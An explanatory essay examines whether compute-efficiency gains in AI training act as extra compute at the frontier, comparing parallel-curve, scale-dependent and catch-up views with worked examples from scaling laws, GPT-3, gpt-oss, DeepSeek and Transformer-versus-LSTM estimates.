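# Do Compute-Efficiency Gains Extend the Frontier of AI Capability?

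## What "less compute for the same performance" means

Developers improve AI models mainly by spending more compute on training or by finding methods that use compute more efficiently. Researchers call the second kind of improvement algorithmic or software progress. They usually measure it by picking a level of performance that some model has already reached and estimating how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it. Forecasters often treat this saving as extra compute for the strongest models, so that a method ten times more efficient counts as much as a training run ten times larger. This assumes that the efficiency gain also holds for the strongest models, which the measurement does not show.

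### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Modern AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that training OpenAI's language models took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 (2019) and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (2023).

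A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Its pretraining loss is its error in predicting text it did not see during training, so lower is better. Loss differs from task performance, which is how well the model scores on things people want done, such as answering questions or writing code. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, similarly distinguish performance, a quantitative measure such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world. They note that performance improves continuously, while a capability may appear abruptly.

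Loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in training compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A scaling law is a fitted curve of this sort. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

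$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is training compute, *L*∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never passes, and α sets how fast the loss above the floor shrinks. On axes that are both logarithmic, this excess loss plots as a straight line with slope −α. In many experiments with language models α is small, which makes progress by brute force expensive. If α is 0.1, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the excess loss, and halving it takes 1,024 times the compute. The law is also a local fit. Different ranges of compute can have different slopes, so a line that fits well over one range may fail further out.

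On a plot of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale and lower loss counting as higher performance, each training method traces one rising curve. A method here includes everything except the amount of compute, such as the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, the quality of the data, and the split of the compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 post *pretraining progress is mostly data* compares advances in model recipes since GPT-2 with the change from an early collection of filtered web pages to far larger ones, filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

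### Reading the plot sideways and upward

A better method's curve lies above and to the left of the old method's. The horizontal gap between the curves is the compute saved at the same performance, and the vertical gap is the performance gained with the same compute. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Their horizontal axis is money, so cheaper chips also shift their curves, but the same two gaps appear when the axis is FLOP.

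Researchers measure efficiency gains by holding performance constant and comparing the compute needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) explains that the scores machine-learning papers usually report are hard to compare, because they come in different units and a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than one from 89% to 94%. Compute can be measured on a single scale by counting operations. Hernandez and Brown fixed performance at the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They trained later networks on the same images and counted the operations each used before it first matched AlexNet. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

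A number of this kind is a fixed-performance gain. It measures the compute saved in reaching an accuracy that somebody had already reached seven years earlier, and the newer networks went on to do better if training continued. It does not measure gains at the frontier, the highest performance that any existing system has reached, or at the largest training budgets in use. Savings in compute and improvements in capability are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states within a few lines that better algorithms let developers train models with fewer resources and that they have let developers build more capable models on a limited hardware budget. Both statements can be true of the past, but the compute saving does not measure the improvement in capability.

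### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to quantify the upward reading. They studied enhancements that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. They measure performance with and without the enhancement at the same training compute *C*, then estimate the training compute *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model. The gain is *C*′/*C*.

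The third step is the hard one because it requires knowing how the old method performs with more compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often settled for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson's team estimated that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train as Toolformer, so the gain on those tests is more than 20-fold. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human examples and preferences, they estimated a gain of more than 3,900-fold for following instructions but found none on many other language benchmarks. A compute-equivalent gain therefore applies only to a particular measure of performance and a particular reference method, the older method used for comparison.

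Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, add a dependence on scale. They define the gain as a function *f* rather than a single number: the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. If *f* has the same value at every budget, the improvement is scale-invariant. If *f* rises or falls as budgets grow, the improvement is scale-dependent. (Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from 2026, keeps the word for improvements that help more at larger scale, the case that most of the debate concerns.)

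Suppose the old method reaches some level of performance with 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the new method reaches the same level with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The ratio of the two, *f*(10²⁵) = 4, is the complete sideways measurement.

A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP will use the whole budget, not just a quarter of it. With the new method, that budget is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method if *f*(4 × 10²⁵) is also 4. But the gain has only been measured at a budget a quarter of that size.

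Forecasts account for efficiency gains using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a named older method. The run above therefore has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the old method. Hernandez and Brown explain the idea by asking how much more compute developers would have needed if they had simply scaled up the models of 2012, with more parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies it to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when raw compute rose roughly 10,000-fold. With a central estimate that pretraining methods become three times more efficient each year, four years add a factor of about 80, so effective compute rose about 800,000-fold. This calculation applies the same factor of 80 whatever the size of the run.

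### Parallel curves, and curves that are not

Multiplying in this way is exact if the new curve is the old one shifted left by a fixed distance on a logarithmic compute axis, because a fixed distance on that axis is a fixed factor. The horizontal gap between the curves is then the same at every level of performance. An explainer in Epoch AI's newsletter draws the curves as two parallel lines and acknowledges that the constant gap makes the picture oversimplified.

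Some estimates assume that the curves are parallel. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to some 230 language models, using a formula in which model size and data grow "effectively" by a factor that depends only on the year. This formula makes the curves parallel. They also tried three versions in which the exponents could differ. These fitted held-out data nearly as well, typically explaining between 0.88 and 0.91 of the variance, against about 0.91 for the main version. The historical data they used therefore hardly distinguish parallel curves from non-parallel ones.

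How much rides on the difference depends on the slopes, and a small calculation shows it. Let both methods follow the power law above with the same floor, and let the old one have α = 0.10. The new method matches the old one's 10²⁵ FLOP with 2.5 × 10²⁴, as before, but has its own exponent α′. Spending the full 10²⁵ multiplies the new method's compute by 4, and so multiplies its excess loss by 4 to the power −α′. To get the same reduction, the old method must grow its budget by some factor *x*, where

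$$x^{-\alpha} = 4^{-\alpha'}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 4^{\alpha'/\alpha}.$$

When the exponents are equal, *x* is 4 and the natural answer is correct. The table shows how much compute the old method would need to match a run of the new method, for three values of α′.

| New method's curve | Gain measured at the old method's 10²⁵ FLOP | A new-method run of 10²⁵ FLOP matches | A new-method run of 10²⁶ FLOP matches |
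|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel (α′ = 0.10) | 4 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Steeper (α′ = 0.12) | 4 | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Flatter (α′ = 0.08) | 4 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

The second column is the same in every row, so the sideways measurement does not distinguish the cases. At the developer's starting budget, assuming parallel curves causes a modest error. At ten times that budget, the forecast gain is 4, but the true gain is 8.4 with the steeper curve or 1.9 with the flatter one. With the flatter curve, the advantage keeps shrinking until the curves cross at about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, beyond which the old method is better. These exponents are illustrative. Gundlach and colleagues report measured ones, from runs far smaller than any at the frontier.

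The advantage of a steeper curve grows with the budget, so a lab that stays at one budget does not benefit from that growth. If researchers track *f* while budgets rise, they will record increasing efficiency even if nobody has invented anything new.

The old method's curve may also level off. Suppose its loss never drops below 2.0, however large the run, while the new method reaches 1.95 with 10²⁵ FLOP. No amount of compute lets the old method match that, so *f* has no value and "effective compute" has no meaning below 2.0, though the new method's advantage there is still real. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, raise this problem for image classifiers, where early models might need "arbitrary amounts of compute" to match recent ones. At any loss above 2.0, the sideways measurement still gives a finite number, which grows without limit as the chosen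 loss approaches 2.0.

A ceiling on performance can also come from the measure rather than the method. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been above 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A new method may still reach that accuracy with a tenth of the compute, but with the same compute as the old method it would score almost no higher, because there is hardly any room left to improve.

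Researchers disagree about which of these pictures fits the largest training runs. On the simplest view, the curves are close enough to parallel that an efficiency gain acts as extra compute at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues argue instead that the biggest gains came from steeper curves, so developers keep benefiting only while training budgets grow. Others think the savings are mainly catch-up progress, which reduces the compute needed to match an earlier model but does little to move the frontier. Hernandez and Brown hint at the opposite view, that new methods reach performance levels that more compute alone could not have reached in practice. If so, the compute saved at old levels understates what better methods contribute.

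## The view that efficiency gains act as extra compute at the frontier

Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold. Over the same years, the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell by a factor of 25. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two figures and estimated that the effective compute of the largest runs had grown 7.5 million-fold. They reasoned that the two trends had to multiply in some way, because developers had more compute and each unit of it could do more.

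The product depends on the counterfactual behind effective compute, in which developers simply scale up 2012 models. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite 2012 team could have done with a huge budget, but nobody can observe that.

Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, with good reason. The factor of 25 comes from training image classifiers to a level of accuracy reached in 2012, while the largest runs of 2018 produced systems that played games or processed language. They thought 25 was probably too low for those fields. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched the quality of a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. It reached that quality about a fifth of the way through its training run and improved further over the rest.

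### Spending the savings

The Transformer run is a small-scale example of the argument. A new method lets a developer train a model as good as the old method's with half the budget. The developer could save the other half, but a better model is worth more than the money, so the developer spends it on a larger network or more data. The old method would have needed twice the budget to produce the resulting model. Holders of this view see no reason why the size of the budget should matter, so they expect the same result in the largest runs.

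Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that savings from efficiency gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", with spending limited only by the company's finances. He wrote the essay after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to leading American models at a lower reported training cost. He calls an improvement that cuts the cost of a given performance a "compute multiplier" and says that every frontier company finds many of them. Most are small, at about 1.2x, but companies sometimes find medium ones of about 2x and occasionally very large ones of about 10x.

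Amodei imagines that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A 2x multiplier lowers the cost of the 60% model to $50 million. His numbers imply a gain of 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, and the other entries in the table are calculated from that rate.

| Multiplier | Cost of a model that solves 60% of the tasks | Score of a $100 million model |
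|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 60% |
| 1.2x | $83 million | 62% |
| 2x | $50 million | 66% |
| 10x | $10 million | 80% |

A small multiplier is barely visible in the last column, but thirteen of them together slightly exceed one 10x breakthrough if their effects multiply. Hernandez and Brown warn that efficiency gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

Amodei also uses the scaling curve to judge DeepSeek's training cost. He guesses that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, so a model trained roughly a year after its American rivals should cost three to four times less. DeepSeek's model was also weaker, by an amount he puts at about 2x on the curve. Multiplying the two factors, he concludes that a training cost about eight times lower would be "on trend". This calculation converts both a year of better methods and a shortfall in performance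 into cost factors, which is valid only if a twofold difference in compute makes the same difference to performance before and after the methods improve.

Amodei knows what his own company spends, but he gives no data on any specific multiplier. He was also arguing that cheaper training does not weaken the case for restricting chip sales to China. His multipliers include ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware, so they cover more than savings in FLOP.

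Spending figures support the economic half of the argument. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. More efficient methods have not led these companies to buy less compute. But the figures are company-wide, so they also include compute for running experiments and serving users.

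Reinvestment can also be delayed. In September 2025, Epoch AI explained why GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. New techniques for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had made post-training (the stage after pretraining) much more productive. With these techniques, a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. OpenAI used part of the gain to reduce total training compute because it could not yet readily scale post-training to the size of GPT-4.5's pretraining. Epoch's analysts expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop. On their account, developers want to reinvest the saved compute but may need time to learn how.

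### Leaders and followers

Efficiency gains also help developers with small budgets, but Pilz and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily erode the leaders' advantage. Their argument rests on a distinction between the access effect and the performance effect, which they adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). That paper makes the same argument about methods that need less data.

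Under the access effect, falling training costs let more people and companies reach a level of performance that only rich developers could reach before. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips had become cheaper. Under the performance effect, everyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model, including the developers who spend the most.

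Pilz and colleagues follow three developers as methods improve: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some ability X. The large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual can train a model with X, the large investor's models are well beyond it. The leaders lose their monopoly on each ability in turn but keep their lead, as long as performance has no ceiling.

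This argument assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone has the same methods. Relaxing either assumption favours the leaders. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4.

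In symbols, if *f*ₜ(*b*) is the performance that a budget *b* buys at time *t*, the performance effect is

$$f_{t+1}(b) > f_t(b).$$

This inequality is weaker than the claim about effective compute. It requires only that the new curve lie above the old one, by any amount, at the budget in question. Even a new method with a flatter curve satisfies it at budgets below the point where the curves cross. Someone can therefore accept that better methods raise the frontier and still doubt that a fourfold saving is worth four times the compute at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues claim only that a gain which helps smaller developers "often" raises the best performance too, and they drew their curves to illustrate the idea, without fitting them to data.

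### GPT-3's budget, five years later

The performance effect can be tested directly by comparing the performance of models trained with the same amount of compute. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in August 2025, used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

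OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b scores 85.3% on MMLU at its highest reasoning setting. It also reports that training the larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and that gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer. If the chips ran at 40% of a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, training gpt-oss-20b took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 took a few times 10²³ at most, so the two models' training compute was the same to within a factor of several.

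Epoch's newsletter converts the difference in scores into a rate using the trend in MMLU scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier, non-reasoning models. Compared with that trend, gpt-oss-20b implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. The estimate is loose, since this range compounds to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years. The trend also covers several generations of models whose methods were improving. Scaling up GPT-3's own recipe would probably have needed more compute than the trend suggests, so the gain over that recipe may be larger.

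gpt-oss-20b is good evidence that better methods can greatly improve performance at a fixed compute budget, but that budget was at the frontier in 2020. GPT-4's training run in 2023 was already on the order of a hundred times larger than GPT-3's. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model released before gpt-oss-20b, scored 93% on MMLU, according to Epoch AI. gpt-oss-20b therefore did not exceed the best performance of earlier models.

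Trained with similar methods and nearly ten times the compute, gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0% on MMLU against 85.3% for gpt-oss-20b, and 80.1% against 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Scores clearly kept improving when the newer methods were used in a larger run. But no one trained a model with GPT-3's methods at that scale for comparison, so we can't tell from these scores whether the newer methods' advantage grew, shrank or stayed the same.

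It is also unclear what produced the higher score. OpenAI trained the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and much of MMLU tests such knowledge. Choosing better data is an improvement in method, but it may raise this score more than it raises general ability. The same trained model scores 80.4% at its lowest reasoning setting, so about five points come from letting it think for longer, which uses more compute when it answers but no extra training compute.

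Distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, would further complicate the comparison because the count of training compute usually leaves out the stronger model. Developers can also train towards a popular test. Epoch's newsletter treats this as a reason to be only slightly more doubtful about fast software progress in general, since models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

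### What has to hold

Treating a saving as extra compute at the frontier assumes that the curves of performance against training compute, with and without the improvement, are close to parallel. Amodei assumes this in his illustration, where a 2x multiplier halves the cost of both the $10 million model and the $100 million model. Hernandez and Brown found some evidence for it. They expected the pace of improvement to depend heavily on the accuracy they chose, but the compute needed halved about every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at that of ResNet-50, a much better classifier. They also found that some networks beat others at every amount of training compute they plotted. Both results support a shift of the whole curve, but they come from a single task and from runs that are tiny by today's standards.

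Agreement among estimates of the yearly rate of efficiency gains gives this view only limited support. A 2026 forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates: a halving of the compute needed every eight months, from Epoch AI; a fourfold gain a year, from Amodei; and about a threefold gain a year, from Gundlach and colleagues. All three describe how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so even perfect agreement would not establish whether the gains act as extra compute in the largest runs.

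The gains must also hold in larger runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a test of three improvements, LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention, on a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth of the size of GPT-2. Together they gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Josephson's team classes them as "compute-independent", meaning that the benefit appears in small models and continues or grows in larger ones. Such gains fit the reinvestment argument best. However, the team tested only one size of model and relied on published literature for larger ones. Josephson thinks that most of the historical gain came from a few advances, above all the Transformer, that help only with a lot of compute.

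A developer must also be able to use the compute it frees. More training usually requires more data, and Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that data are sufficient. They cite a 2022 forecast that developers could exhaust the supply of high-quality text by 2026. Methods that learn more from each example may ease such a shortage, but methods that only reduce the compute needed to process each example do not.

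Finally, the performance measure must have room to improve and must track something people want. Amodei's imaginary coding test has room at $100 million, but at 20 points for every tenfold increase in spending, a $10 billion model would score 100%, and no multiplier could improve its result. In practice, improvements can stop helping sooner. For example, Pilz and colleagues describe a voice-controlled application that recognises a fixed set of commands, which gains nothing from a better model of rare words. For general-purpose models, the worry is more that a measure may keep improving while the abilities people care about do not. Josephson's team measured its 3.5-fold gain on pretraining loss and did not test whether the models became better at any task.

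## The view that efficiency gains depend on growing compute

Before 2017, most leading neural language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. Transformers then replaced them. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines that developers switched in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of their training runs. If a Transformer is *N* times more efficient than an LSTM in runs of 2018's size and 10*N* times more efficient in runs of 2025's size, the measured gain over LSTMs would grow tenfold over those seven years, or about 39% a year, although nobody had improved the method.

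### A stock of methods or a flow

Some researchers think most of the measured efficiency gains come from a few methods whose advantage over older ones grows with compute budgets. The more common view, which Amodei's account reflects, is that new methods arrive steadily, each with its own efficiency multiplier.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they reconstruct up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the switch to Transformers and a correction to how developers split a training budget between a larger model and more data. The recipe that Kaplan's team published in 2020 put too little into data, which reduced efficiency slightly in small runs and more in large ones. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with a recipe named after their model Chinchilla. The smaller changes to Transformers that Gundlach's team tested gave modest gains that hardly varied with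 scale.

The stock may be larger than that. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into many sections and uses only a few of them for each word. Gundlach's team used a constant twofold gain from the literature for this design. J. Tillman's notes on scale-dependent algorithms for Forethought cite two papers in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but either would add the design to the stock.

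Josephson reaches a similar conclusion, mainly from published work on successive generations of models. He credits methods that depend on compute with perhaps 99% of the historical gain and estimates the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times or more in large runs. His team's own experiments add little support. For example, they found that multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, gave no training gain in a small model. But they measured training loss, which would not show a memory saving at any scale.

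If a newer algorithm's lead over older ones widens with compute, a statistical estimate could mistake that effect for progress over time. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, the efficiency factor depends only on the year, but the training compute of notable models also grew about 4.1-fold a year. How much of their estimate arises this way depends on the data. If the data include small and large Transformers from the same year, the fit can capture how much faster Transformers improve with compute and attribute little of their lead to the year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Parker Whitfill, who argues that correcting for the link between compute and efficiency may cut estimated progress by about an order of magnitude.

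Growing compute budgets cannot explain efficiency gains at a fixed level of accuracy, because an unchanged method always needs the same compute to reach that level. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and this fall must come from better methods.

Anson Ho, who led the study with the year-based formula, accepts the argument in part. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. His best guess for software progress is about tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 roughly a million times more efficient. The two designs do not look different enough to account for that. Ho thinks that a few methods whose gains grow with scale explain part of the gap and that better training data explain much of the rest. He is wary of the evidence for scale-dependent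 gains because Gundlach's team extrapolated from small runs across about five orders of magnitude. He also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

### If the largest runs had stopped growing

The two readings differ most clearly on what would have happened if the largest training runs had stopped growing in 2018 while researchers kept enough compute for their experiments. If progress is a flow of methods that work equally well at any scale, efficiency would have kept improving at about the same rate. If it is instead a stock of methods whose advantage grows with compute, the Transformer's lead would have stayed at its 2018 value, and progress would have slowed sharply because only the smaller improvements would have added to efficiency.

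Tillman quantifies a similar comparison, using an earlier version of Gundlach's estimates. With compute budgets growing as they did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. Had compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to Transformers, without which the doubling time at 10¹⁸ FLOP would be far longer.

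These figures are rough, since they rest on extrapolation and the underlying estimates have been revised. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain up to 2023 at 6,930-fold in one version of their paper and at 3,360-fold in a later one. The direction of the comparison is more reliable than its size, because holding the compute budget fixed removes some of the measured progress as long as Transformers have a steeper scaling curve than LSTMs.

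### The same models, two rates of progress

If a method's lead widens with compute, its measured rate of progress depends on the method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense Transformers, which use the whole network on every word.

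The table shows such a series over three years. The starting gain of 1,000 over LSTMs is illustrative, and training compute grows 4.1-fold each year.

| Year | Training compute, relative to the start | Gain over LSTMs | Gain over dense Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,657 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 4,331 | 2 |

Over the three years, effective compute grows about 300-fold relative to LSTMs and 69-fold relative to dense Transformers. Both figures are correct for the same models, because an LSTM needs 300 times more compute to improve as much as a Transformer does with 69 times more.

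A forecaster who uses the 300-fold figure to estimate how much a Transformer would improve with 300 times more compute is mixing the two units. This counts the Transformer's advantage twice, once in the multiplier and again in its steeper curve.

The 63% also depends on how fast budgets grow. Suppose the lead over LSTMs rises as a power β of training compute, and compute grows by a factor *g* each year. The lead then grows each year by the factor

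$$g^{\beta}.$$

If compute budgets grow by a factor of *g* = 4.1 a year, a rate of 63% a year requires β of about 0.35, so a tenfold larger budget multiplies the lead over LSTMs by about 2.2. If budgets stop growing, *g* is 1 and the yearly factor is 1 for any β, so the lead remains but no longer grows.

A developer planning next year's model already uses Transformers and cannot make the switch again. What matters for the new model is the gain over the method the developer would otherwise use. In the example that gain is constant, and the new model is better only because its training run is larger. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even certainty of future exponential gains over a fixed old method would not guarantee any progress over current methods. This holds even if the trend continues, because the gain over LSTMs could keep growing for as long as budgets do while researchers discover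 nothing.

The example gives 0% because the series contains no new methods after the first model and a mixture of experts is assumed to give the same twofold gain at every scale. If that gain grows with compute, as the papers Tillman cites suggest, the series would show progress against dense Transformers too, even without a new method. The 0% figure is also not an estimate of recent progress. Gundlach's team covered innovations up to 2023 and left out later ones such as new kinds of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful outputs.

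### Larger gains, paid for with compute

People who hold this view expect efficiency gains to be largest at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods improved efficiency 3,360-fold at the training budgets of 2023, but perhaps only 20-fold in runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. The smaller gain is less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from ten years of hardware progress under Moore's law, the historical doubling of chips' computing power about every two years. By these estimates, a hobbyist has gained less from new methods than from new chips, while the largest developers have gained far more from new methods.

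This view is more optimistic than Amodei's account while budgets grow and more pessimistic when they do not. If a method halves the cost of his $10 million model and has a steeper scaling curve than the old method, it cuts the cost of his $100 million model by more than half, so a measurement at $10 million understates the saving at $100 million.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful case because its developer had limited access to advanced chips. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The final run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100. He argues that DeepSeek's most important methods, including its mixture-of-experts design, work best at scale. On his account, DeepSeek saved so much compute because its run, though far smaller than Meta's, was still large enough for those methods to work well. But the case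 also fits the view that efficiency gains act as extra compute however much a developer has, since nobody trained matched models with and without each method at several scales.

### Finding methods that pay off only at scale

A method whose advantage grows with compute may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it should replace. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would keep developers from getting the larger gains from methods they already have and make new methods harder to discover.

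The correction to Kaplan's recipe fits this argument. Byrnes gives two likely reasons why it came only in 2022: the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and exposing it required a set of expensive runs.

Tillman adds that larger runs make such methods easier to spot. If nobody had invented the Transformer, a good one built in 2026 might be 1,000 times more efficient than an LSTM. Even a badly built one might be 100 times more efficient, and researchers would easily notice it. Tillman pictures a separate pool of possible methods at each scale, which researchers can use once budgets are large enough. On this view, growth in compute keeps making new methods available, so researchers are not drawing on a fixed stock, though nobody knows how much the next pool holds.

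Tom Davidson, who also led the study that introduced the compute-equivalent gain, disputes the discovery argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion would involve AI systems accelerating AI research without any additional chips. Davidson considers the objection that research depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, for example ones that use 1% of a lab's compute. He replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions. He also thinks that if the objection were right, progress should already have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer experiments near that size were possible.

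The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some support to extrapolating. Their final runs took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, and the Transformer's steeper curve was already visible. Training a method at several small scales and comparing slopes can therefore reveal an advantage that a single small run would understate. But Gundlach's team knew which design to test and had years of published advice on tuning it, advantages that a researcher with a new idea lacks.

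The steady pace of progress is weaker evidence for Davidson's position because the meaning of the efficiency figures is in dispute. He takes them as a sign of continued discovery, but if the stock reading is right, measured efficiency would have kept rising with budgets even if researchers were finding fewer new methods.

Josephson accepts that labs do not need constant runs at frontier scale, but he thinks the experiments now called small use far more compute than they once did. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small compared with GPT-4's training run but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. He suspects that experiments of this size are large enough to reveal which methods will work at scale, and that labs with the most compute keep an advantage because they can run them. Experiments may have shrunk as a fraction of the largest runs while growing in absolute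 size. Davidson's ten years include no period in which absolute size stopped growing, so we cannot tell from them whether extrapolation would have been enough without that growth.

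## The view that efficiency gains mainly help others catch up

A developer with little compute can make progress by following the leaders, without finding any new method. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months of o1's release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. These figures would imply a tenfold efficiency gain, but R1 only approached a level that o1 had already reached. On the catch-up view, most measured gains similarly reduce the compute needed for abilities that another developer has already demonstrated, and do much less to improve the best models.

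### Following and leading

Aaron Scher, whose estimate of software progress is among those Epoch AI has collected, distinguished catch-up progress from frontier progress in December 2025. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after a model first shows it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods raise the highest capability, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up determines how soon an ability spreads to developers with small budgets, while frontier progress matters more for whether a software intelligence explosion could happen. Scher's median estimate of 16-fold a year is for catch-up progress.

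He expects catch-up to be faster in some respects because followers can train on the outputs of the leader's model and know that its level of capability can be reached. Epoch AI calls the second advantage a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough persuades others that the effort will succeed. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outlines of its design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute but scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient of the two overall.

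The measured rate of catch-up also depends on how efficient the first model was. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for the same performance would fall about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. Epoch AI doubts that the comparison reflects genuine software progress. A simpler explanation is that Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level of performance.

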